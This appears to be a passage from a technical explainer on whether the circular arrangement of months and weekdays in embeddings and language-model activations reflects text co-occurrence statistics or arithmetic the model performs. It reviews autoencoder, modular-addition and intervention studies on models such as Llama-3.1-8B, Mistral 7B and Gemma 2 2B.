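| Large model's input layer | Predict the next token | Dozens of layers | No published test found |

The first row is the strongest evidence because nobody trained anything on the text. The theorems also apply most directly to that row. Storan and colleagues warn that their results concern word embeddings and that extending the results to a language model's activations depends on an empirical premise.

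### Doesn't word2vec have a task too?

Word2vec also learns by prediction, so one could argue that its vectors, like a language model's, may be shaped by the downstream computation that uses them. In word2vec, that computation is very small, just the inner product of two vectors.

But word2vec's computation can't do calendar arithmetic. It takes two words and returns one number for how well they go together. If the months lie on a circle, the inner product of January and May depends on the angle between them. Completing "Four months from January is" requires combining a month with a number to get another month, and word2vec has no step that does this, such as rotating January by four months to reach May.

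Levy and Goldberg proved that the best answers to word2vec's task are the entries of a shifted PMI table. These answers are therefore known in advance, and the task rewards only what is already in the counts. The month circles in text8 and Wikipedia come from factorizing the counts directly, so the argument doesn't depend on word2vec.

Having a prediction task is therefore a poor dividing line. Imagine a language model with separate input and output tables and no layers between them. It would score the next token $j$ after token $i$ by the inner product of their rows. With enough dimensions, its best scores would be

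$$\log P(j\mid i)=\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)+\log P(j)$$

up to a constant for each $i$, where the PMI counts only pairs in which $j$ directly follows $i$. This model predicts the next token, just as GPT-2 does, but its tables are a factorization of pair counts. Only when layers come between the two tables can the model combine "four", "months" and "January", and only then could arithmetic shape the rows.

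### The months in an autoencoder

The middle of the ranking depends on experiments by Prieto and colleagues. They started from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, removed common function words and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. They then grouped the text into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and listed which of the 10,000 words appeared in each block. This gave 1,621,198 lists for training and 180,133 for checking the results. The lists omit word order and how often each word occurs.

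The autoencoder uses the same weights $W$ to compress such a list, $f$, into $m$ numbers and to rebuild it:

$$\hat f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f+b)$$

The offset $b$ has one entry per word, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each word's column of $m$ numbers in $W$ is the same in every passage, so these columns are a static embedding too. The inner products in $W^\top W$ determine how much one word being present raises the estimate for another.

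Prieto and colleagues found the circle of months in the columns of $W$, which have 1,000 dimensions. They also found it when they skipped the network and computed principal components from the month entries of the lists, so the network's circle matches one that was already in the data before training. They repeated the experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and found an ordered circle of weekdays.

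The network makes some use of this geometry. When "Christmas" is the only word in the list, the autoencoder rebuilds it with a value of only about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 per cent of the held-out passages that contain "Christmas", the other words bring the value closer to 1, and "December" is one of the words that help. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so a list of months doesn't produce a false "Christmas". The circle therefore helps the network predict which words belong together, although the network never has to count months. This is why an autoencoder ranks below word2vec.

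Prieto and colleagues also trained a linear decoder, without the ReLU, to recover which months were present from the compressed numbers, and it succeeded almost perfectly (R² of 0.98). This figure doesn't measure how circular the months are, because twelve months with a separate direction each would score at least as well. The evidence against that arrangement is their finding that no two months were at right angles. A flat circle has only two coordinates, so it couldn't store twelve nearly independent yes-or-no facts. The months must spread over about twelve dimensions, and the circle lies in the plane where they vary most.

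Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had earlier studied learning in linear networks in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019). Karkada and colleagues note that a linear network in that paper developed a circular hidden representation when it was trained on artificial data from a ring. The layers of a linear network multiply out to a single matrix, however many there are, so its result is close to the factorization of a table. Prieto and colleagues extended this work to real text and to a network with a ReLU.

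### When the circle disappears

The ReLU gives the network an alternative to the circle. In their test with twelve artificial features, Prieto and colleagues picked a point on a ring for each list, added noise and made features near that point the most likely to be switched on. Features close together on the ring therefore tended to appear together.

The table gives the inner products for an ideal version of each arrangement the network went through as it grew, scaled so that each feature's inner product with itself is 1.

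| Dimensions | Arrangement | Neighbours | Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Circle | 0.87 | −1 |
| 6 | Opposite pairs | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | Separate directions | 0 | 0 |

Six dimensions are just enough to hold twelve features in opposite pairs, one pair per axis. Suppose January has the value 1 on some axis and July has −1. If a passage mentions only January, the inner products are 1 for January and −1 for July, and the ReLU turns the −1 into zero, which gives exactly the right answer. If a passage mentions both months, they cancel and the network loses both, but such passages may be rare.

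Placing months in opposite pairs preserves very little of the calendar's structure. January is opposite July but at right angles to both February and April, so the angles don't show which of those two is closer to January in the year. The Fourier modes that go round the year once, three times and five times all have equal strength, so the first two principal components no longer pick out the calendar circle. A linear autoencoder can't use this pairing trick because it has no cut-off at zero, so it keeps the strongest Fourier modes when it lacks room for all of them.

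In real text, different groups of words lose their order at different autoencoder sizes. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals in a series of autoencoders trained on WikiText. At one size, both groups were in order. At a larger size, the months were at right angles to each other, while the numerals were still in sequence.

Word frequency could explain the difference. If a word appears in a share $p$ of the passages, its variance is $p(1-p)$, which is the most error the network can remove by giving the word its own direction. The variance is 0.16 for a word in a fifth of the passages and about 0.01 for a word in a hundredth. Months are probably more common than most Roman numerals in Wikipedia, so they would get their own directions first. Prieto and colleagues found that an autoencoder with 800 dimensions could reconstruct the 522 most frequent words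 without the ReLU but needed it for 4,073 others, with an R² of 0.5 as the dividing line.

Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, can preserve the order of the months even when there are enough dimensions to give each month its own direction. The penalty is 12 for twelve separate directions of length 1 or for six opposite pairs, but only 2 for projecting the months onto a flat circle.

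The four seasons from the earlier example show the effect. Take the values in that table as covariances and give a linear autoencoder all four dimensions. Suppose it reproduces a wave of variance $\lambda$ with strength $s$. The error is $\lambda(1-s)^2$ and the weights cost $s$, so with a penalty of $\gamma$ training minimizes

$$\lambda(1-s)^2+\gamma s$$

The minimum is at $s=1-\gamma/(2\lambda)$, or at zero if that is negative. Weak waves shrink the most. The circle has a variance of 0.9 and the alternating wave 0.3, so a penalty of 0.4 leaves the circle with a strength of 0.78 and the alternating wave with 0.33. Adding up the waves gives these inner products:

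| Penalty $\gamma$ | Season with itself | Neighbouring seasons | Opposite seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.21 | −0.12 |

With the penalty, neighbours are again more alike than opposites. At 0.6, the alternating wave disappears, leaving only the constant and the circle.

Prieto and colleagues' direct evidence on weight decay comes from clusters of related words, such as sports terms or names. These clusters faded as the autoencoder grew from 200 to 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The same argument applies to months, but the cluster results alone don't demonstrate that weight decay has the same effect there.

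A network that only has to reproduce its input learns a circle from cyclic statistics only if it is also short of dimensions or penalized for large weights.

Large language models seem to meet the first condition easily. The autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions had ten words per dimension, while the smallest GPT-2 has about 65 tokens per dimension (50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions) and Gemma 2 2B has about 111. But the comparison is loose, because an autoencoder compresses a whole passage into one vector, while an input layer holds only one token at each position. Even random rows would usually be enough to distinguish tokens in the input layer. The shortage of dimensions matters more at the output, where a single vector has to produce scores for the whole vocabulary, and in later layers that combine several words.

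### A transformer that only has to remember

Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer on WikiText-103. At each position in a 512-word window, it had to list every word that had appeared so far. Its vocabulary had 16,000 words, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers, and it used the same vectors for input and output. They call it a two-layer transformer, but they describe a single block with one attention layer and one feed-forward network.

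The months again formed a circle in calendar order in the first two principal components of the shared table. The task does not require counting months. But the model has to pack up to 512 words into 768 numbers, and it was trained with weight decay, so both conditions that favour a circle in the autoencoder were present.

Errors now reach the table through attention and a feed-forward network, which brings the result closer to a real language model but makes it less isolated. The table is also tied between input and output, so it is impossible to tell which role produced the circle. The evidence is a plot, without a score or a comparison with shuffled labels, so it does not show how much of the variation the circle accounts for.

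Recalling words is also an easier task than predicting the next one. Working out a date sometimes helps with next-token prediction, as in a sentence about a three-month contract that starts in April, but it was no help in the small transformer's recall task.

### What is known about large models' tables

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether weekdays or months form a circle in the input embeddings of GPT-2, Llama, Gemma or a newer model. Studies of these words usually begin after the first layer. For example, Gupta and colleagues found the weekdays in calendar order at every layer they fitted in Llama-3.1-8B, from layer 2 to layer 28.

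The closest result comes from Karkada and colleagues, who gave Gemma 2 2B prompts containing only a month name. The activation after the first block therefore depends almost entirely on that month's row in the embedding table. The months already form a circle in these activations, apart from the misplaced May. But the first block could have created the circle, because it can turn twelve different rows into twelve new vectors in almost any arrangement.

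Fu and colleagues took the embedding table rows for the numbers 0 to 999 and measured how strongly their values repeat at each interval. GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 all showed peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10. So did the static embeddings GloVe and FastText, which supports the view that such patterns come from text.

However, the peaks are weak evidence of useful structure. Fu and colleagues found them even in a list of how often each number occurs. Round numbers are presumably more common than others, which alone would make the frequencies repeat every ten. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to frequency, the peaks remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. To separate numbers by last digit, the network needed information about which words and numbers appear together.

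An analyst could misread the months in the same way. If summer months are more common than winter ones and a coordinate of the embedding table follows frequency, that coordinate will show a yearly wave even if co-occurrence plays no part. But April and October could then have the same value, so a circle needs a second wave, shifted by a quarter of a year, to separate them.

Lee and colleagues didn't test months or weekdays either, but their lists of nearest neighbours show that an embedding table can contain some order. In GPT-2 medium, the tokens closest to "2018" are "2019", "2017", "2020", "2021", "2022" and "2016". This makes a circle of months plausible, though being close to the right years is a much weaker property than lying on a circle.

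The missing test would take little compute, because it only requires reading embedding rows from published models. An analyst would take the twelve month names in one written form, since GPT-2 has different tokens for a word with and without a space before it. The checks for static embeddings would then apply unchanged. Weekdays are convenient because each is a single token in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

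Gupta and colleagues found the shortest closed route through the activations for the seven days in the full space and confirmed that it followed calendar order. This test doesn't depend on choosing a plane, and it would also work on an embedding layer. The analyst would still need to check that no single step is unusually long, because days arranged in order along an open curve could pass too.

If a model has separate input and output embedding tables, the test should cover both. A circle in only the output table would suggest that it comes from months fitting similar passages. GPT-2 is a good first candidate, even though it uses the same table for input and output. Engels and colleagues found circles in its activations but reported that it had only trivial accuracy on their calendar questions, so a circle in its table is unlikely to come from skill at those questions.

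Finding a circle would not show what produced it. One test would be to train several models on the same text, the first with no layers between the input and output tables and each later one with more, and compare the rows for the months. If the circle appears with no layers and changes little as they are added, those layers aren't needed to explain it.

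## How can a circle left by the text be told from one a model computes with?

A circle left by the text can look exactly like one that a model uses for arithmetic, so researchers need evidence beyond its shape. They can check whether the counts in the training data could have produced the circle. They can also change the circle inside a running model and see whether the model's answers change. For months and weekdays in language models, the counts fit the circles well, and the evidence that models calculate with the circles is weaker than it first seemed.

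### Circles that counts can't explain

Small networks trained on modular addition, like the one Prieto and colleagues used, are the clearest case of a circle that doesn't come from co-occurrence. Each pair of numbers appears only once in the data, so with a wrap at 12, 3 would appear with 4 as often as with 9. Apart from pairs randomly held back for testing, all pairs have the same PMI, so an embedding built from the counts would make all the numbers equally similar. In a full addition table, each number also occurs once with every possible answer, so counting the answers doesn't reveal the cycle, which shows only in the relation between the two numbers and their answer.

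The task itself explains why circles form anyway. A circle lets the network work out the cosine and sine of the sum, and it can then give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\frac{2\pi n(a+b-c)}{N}$$

which is highest when $c$ is correct. With $N=12$ and a wave that goes round once ($n=1$), the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.87, which is a thin margin. Adding a wave that goes round five times makes it much wider:

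| Steps from the correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once round | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Five times round | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A wave that goes round once in twelve months and one that goes round five times work equally well for adding months, because multiplying every month's number by 5 preserves addition modulo 12. In co-occurrence counts, the once-round wave is stronger, since neighbouring months appear together most often. If the strongest circle ran January, June, November, April and so on, it would therefore point to arithmetic, whereas a circle in calendar order could come from either the text or arithmetic.

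The removal test described earlier shows that the network also uses its circles. Accuracy stayed at 94 per cent when Prieto and colleagues kept only the sine and cosine directions, which removed over 90 per cent of the dimensions, but fell to 3 per cent when they removed those directions instead. The circles are therefore almost sufficient for the task, and the network cannot do it without them.

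The same test works for shapes other than circles. Another network learned the relative positions of the 1,000 largest US cities, such as that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear readout trained on the embeddings of some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98, so the network had learned a map. Keeping only the two map coordinates lowered accuracy from 98 per cent to 93, while removing them lowered it to 22 per cent, about what guessing among the four possible directions would give.

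Prieto and colleagues call such coordinates value-coding features, because they hold a quantity the network uses, such as a latitude or a cosine. A presence-coding feature only records whether something is there, such as a word in a passage. To tell which kind produced a shape, they compare the shape with the data. If items close together in the shape also tend to occur together in the data, as in their month circle from Wikipedia, statistics can explain the shape. If the items are uncorrelated, the shape must come from the task.

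This criterion is about where a shape comes from, and it is decisive only when the data have no matching pattern. The data do have one for the months, so we need experiments on the model to find out whether it also computes with their circle.

### Changing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues first argued that models compute with these circles. They gave three models every question of the form "Two days from Monday is" for up to seven days, and the equivalent month questions for up to twelve months.

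| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 does about as well as guessing, despite its circles. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the circle during the calculation:

1. They took the activations at the day name, kept the top five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to positions on a circle.
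2. In a question about Monday, they replaced Monday's position on the circle with, say, Thursday's.
3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, which removed other traces of Monday.
4. They let the model finish and compared its scores for the old answer, Wednesday, and the new one, Saturday.

The experiment covered 294 combinations of weekdays and 1,584 of months. In the early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day or month. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new weekday's score was on average 2.58 higher than the old one's, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1.

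However, with five components and only seven days, a linear map could place the days around a circle in a random order with an average R² of about 5/6, even if the components carried only the identity of the day. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the calendar order matters.

Engels and colleagues also ran a stricter version, taking the plane of the circle from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recurring parts without using labels. They found this plane by searching about 2,000 groups of parts, so it's no surprise that it looks round, but the search didn't guarantee that changing it would affect the answers. Changing it did affect them, with a difference of 2.01 at layer 8 and 2.32 at layer 6, where the circle fitted at layer 8 had no effect.

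They also moved the point to positions that don't correspond to any day, from the centre of the circle out to twice the usual radius. The results imply that Mistral 7B uses the point's angle to determine the day.

All this is good evidence that later layers take the day from the circle, but it doesn't show what they do next. They could rotate the point by two sevenths of a turn, or identify the day as Monday and do the calculation in some other form.

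Engels and colleagues suspected a method like rotation. At the last word of the question, they subtracted everything that the starting day alone or the number alone could explain. The remainder formed a very clear circle of answers at layer 25 of Mistral 7B. They suggested that the model might be using trigonometry, as the small addition networks do.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August". The model first adds 6 to 8, as in ordinary addition, and later layers turn the sum, 14, into February.

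They began by finding where the model combines the month and the number. At each layer, they searched for a few directions along which swapping values between two questions changes the answer as expected. At the last token, just before the feed-forward network of layer 18, swapping the month worked in 93 per cent of cases and swapping the number in 98 per cent. Just after that network, swapping the answer itself worked in 85 per cent.

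They then transplanted results between different kinds of question. Moving the result of "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February, and such transplants worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly unaided. Moving the result of a month question into a plain sum gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never gave the name of a month.

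A sum of 3 and a sum of 15 both mean March, so they are the same point on a circle of twelve. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted them, the model produced different numbers, which is strong evidence against a rotation of the calendar circle. Even among month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transplant revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model made its mistake when turning the sum into a month.

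The circles that take part in this calculation are circles of numbers. At layer 18, the sum has a position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 3 is at 108 degrees and 15 at 180, so the model can tell them apart. Feucht and colleagues located these circles using only plain sums. When they changed positions on the circles during questions about months, weekdays and hours, the answers moved as predicted on average. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold to get this effect, and it failed on some questions, so later layers probably use other information too.

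A group of 28 neurons performs most of layer 18's share of the addition. They divide into clusters, one for each period. Each neuron contributes a vector in the plane of its cluster's circle, and these vectors add up to one that points at the sum's position on that circle. For four hours after 18:00, the clusters with periods 5 and 10 both point at 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 or by 10.

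Feucht and colleagues switched off these neurons, and then did the reverse, switching off every other neuron in the same feed-forward network:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons on | The 28 neurons off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The cyclic questions here span at most one full cycle. Without the 28 neurons, accuracy on months is still more than four times chance, so other parts of the model must contribute.

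The calendar circle is present at the word "August" throughout the layers. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, Feucht and colleagues could find a reliable calendar circle only from layers 22 to 25 onwards, after the model had finished the addition.

### How far do the two results conflict?

The measurements are compatible, because Engels and colleagues intervened at the name of the day or month, before the calculation. A model that adds numbers also has to start from the month in the question. If changing the circle turns August into March, the model adds 6 to 3 instead of to 8 and gives September, just as it would if it rotated the circle. The two papers conflict over how the model then calculates the answer, and Feucht and colleagues have much more direct evidence about that, at least for Llama-3.1-8B.

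The late circle of answers also fits both accounts. To produce "February", the last activation has to match February's row in the model's output table. If the rows for the months lie on a circle, the activations that match them will tend to lie on one too. The late circle could therefore come from the text statistics behind the output table, whatever method the model used to reach February. This is a guess, but comparing the late circle with the rows of the output table would test it.

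The transplants are better evidence for addition than the search for calendar circles, because they don't depend on that search and it could have missed a circle at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues searched only within the top five principal components. Engels and colleagues couldn't see the answer circle in Mistral's top components until they had subtracted the effects of the day and the number.

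The argument from errors is weaker too. Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when it was larger. Feucht and colleagues argue that if the model rotated a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. But in the earlier paper, Llama 3 8B got 143 of the 144 month questions right, even though 78 of the 144 cross the end of the year. The difficulty evidently doesn't arise with every model and every wording.

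Mistral 7B gave 19 wrong months, and 18 of them were one month out. Either a slightly wrong rotation or a slightly wrong sum would produce such errors, so they don't help to decide between the two.

The account is least complete for weekdays, where the intervention by Engels and colleagues worked best. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted weekday results into plain sums, the numbers came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the 28 neurons matter for weekdays, but they don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

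They also didn't analyse how 14 becomes February. That step wraps at 12, so a calendar circle could still play a part in it. They studied only one model, and Mistral 7B, where the answer circle was clearest, might use a different method.

### A ring or seven separate points?

If a model treated the week as a continuous circle, positions between the days might stand for times of day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay a little closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did.

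Gupta and colleagues tested the idea with sentences that paired each of 22 clock times with each day. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clock time shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the hours filled the space between days evenly, midnight would lie about 22 to 30 degrees from the middle of the day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8 per cent) of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the ring.

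They then took sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved Wednesday's activation halfway along the ring towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A move of the same length in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by up to 1.8 hours. A random move had almost no effect. The negative result is convincing because the late-early move shows that a change of this size can alter the predicted hour.

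Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the gaps either. When a sentence became less definite about the day, its activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the activations fell into seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the movement that the surrounding text caused in all seven days together. Before the subtraction, the positions looked widely scattered, mostly because of that shared movement.

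They also moved activations at a steady speed around a smooth curve through the seven days. When they did this at layer 2, the model's later activations and predictions changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output. Part of the stepwise pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, but some of it remained after they excluded those names. They caution that weekdays are a discrete concept, so a continuous one such as colour might behave differently.

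We would expect word counts to leave seven separate points, since there are only seven names to count. But adding whole days also needs only seven positions, so the result doesn't rule out that the model adds days by rotating around the circle. It does suggest that the model is unlikely to use the circle to track the time of day.

Other words appear in the gaps of the circles that Engels and colleagues extracted from Mistral 7B. "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January. Co-occurrence easily explains this, because "winter" appears in the same passages as both months. Neither word has an obvious use in counting days or months. I think this is some of the best evidence that the circle in a language model comes from the text.

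### What the counts predict in Gemma 2 2B

Karkada and colleagues compared their count-based theory with Gemma 2 2B. They used only Wikipedia to estimate how quickly co-occurrence falls off with the gap between months, and calculated the shape the months should form. They then read Gemma's activations at the name of each month after the words "The month of the year is".

Gemma's shape agrees closely with the predicted one. Its months form a closed loop in calendar order, with the predicted ripple in the third component, and their inner products depend mainly on how far apart the months are. The theory also matches Gemma's open curve of historical years and its slowly varying patterns among US states. The parameters for months and years come from Wikipedia counts, so Karkada and colleagues didn't adjust them to fit Gemma. However, the comparison is between plots, and a numerical score tested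 against shuffled labels would strengthen it.

Some features of Gemma's activations have no counterpart in the theory. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations although they are a century apart. In the activations for US states, the strongest pattern separates two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their maps.

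"May" lies off the circle of months. When a prompt makes clear that the word means the month, it moves onto the circle, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues say their theory, which gives each word a single vector, doesn't explain how the network does this.

So part of the circle's regularity in Gemma comes from processing inside the network. That processing identifies which sense of "May" the sentence uses, and it need not involve counting months. A model's computation can therefore help shape a circle even if the model never calculates with it.

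### Static embeddings as a baseline

Static embeddings can show how much of a shape is available from word associations alone. *World Properties without World Models* uses them to test published claims about what language models represent. It repeats the analyses with static word vectors in place of the models' activations, keeping the same kind of decoder and averaging the vectors when a name or sentence has several words.

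| Property | Measure | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.87 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Year of a person's death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.78 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Pain in a sentence | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 (25 models) |

AUC is the chance that a sentence about pain scores higher than one from the comparison set, so guessing gives 0.5. The static vectors achieve a large part of Llama-2-7B's performance on all three tasks. Much of Llama-2-7B's lead comes from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which are separate for people or places that share a name, reached about 0.8 for both coordinates and year of death.

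For circles, the equivalent would be to test static vectors and activations with the same words and the same score. If the static vectors do as well, the circle in the activations is not evidence that the model computes with it. The months are disordered in GloVe, so almost any language model would look good by comparison, and the months from Wikipedia counts are a fairer baseline. Ideally, the static vectors would be built from the language model's own training text.

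A better score than the baseline wouldn't prove that a language model computes with the circle either, because the model can also pick up richer word associations from context, as it does for "May".

The circle of answers is a different matter, because averaged word vectors can't produce it at all. The average for "six months after August" is a part that depends on the month plus a part that depends on the number. Any linear readout therefore has the form $f(m)+g(k)$ for month $m$ and number $k$. On the circle of answers, the first coordinate is

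$$\cos\frac{2\pi(m+k)}{12}$$

This averages to zero over the twelve numbers for any fixed month, and over the twelve months for any fixed number. The best fit of the form $f(m)+g(k)$ is therefore zero everywhere, with an R² of 0. The same holds for the sine.

A circle of answers thus requires something that combines the month with the number. It doesn't show how the model computes the answer, since a model that adds first and then converts the sum to a month also produces a circle. *World Properties without World Models* likewise does not extend its baseline to causal findings.

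### Evidence that a circle is functional

A calendar circle is functional if the model uses positions on it to work out the answer. The best evidence would be a controlled intervention on the circle itself, at the place where the model forms the answer.

The location of an intervention matters because every method of computing the answer uses the starting month. In Llama-3.1-8B, the month and the number combine at the last token in layer 18, so an intervention at the word "August" is too early to distinguish rotation from addition. An intervention at layer 28 may be too late, since it may only change which word the model is about to produce.

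If a model computes with the circle, turning it by three months at the right place should move every answer by three months, including answers that cross New Year. One version of the experiment should leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Engels and colleagues set the rest to its average, which shows that the circle carries enough information, but not that the model normally relies on it. Removing the circle tests whether it does. If accuracy stays high, the model either doesn't need the circle or has another copy of the same information.

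Several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- A change of the same size in another direction, as in the experiment on clock times, shows whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.
- A fitted circle with the months in shuffled order shows whether the calendar order matters or only the ability to tell the months apart.
- A transplant into a plain sum shows whether the model holds 14 or only February.

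The small addition network passes the removal test almost perfectly. Llama's number circles come fairly close to the standard, since changing them at layer 18 shifts the answers, but only after a tenfold enlargement. The calendar circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have passed an intervention only at the name of the day or month. Mistral 7B would be a good model for the full test because it has a circle that affects its answers and a clear circle of answers at layer 25. The intervention would be at the last token, in the layers where the circle of answers is still forming.
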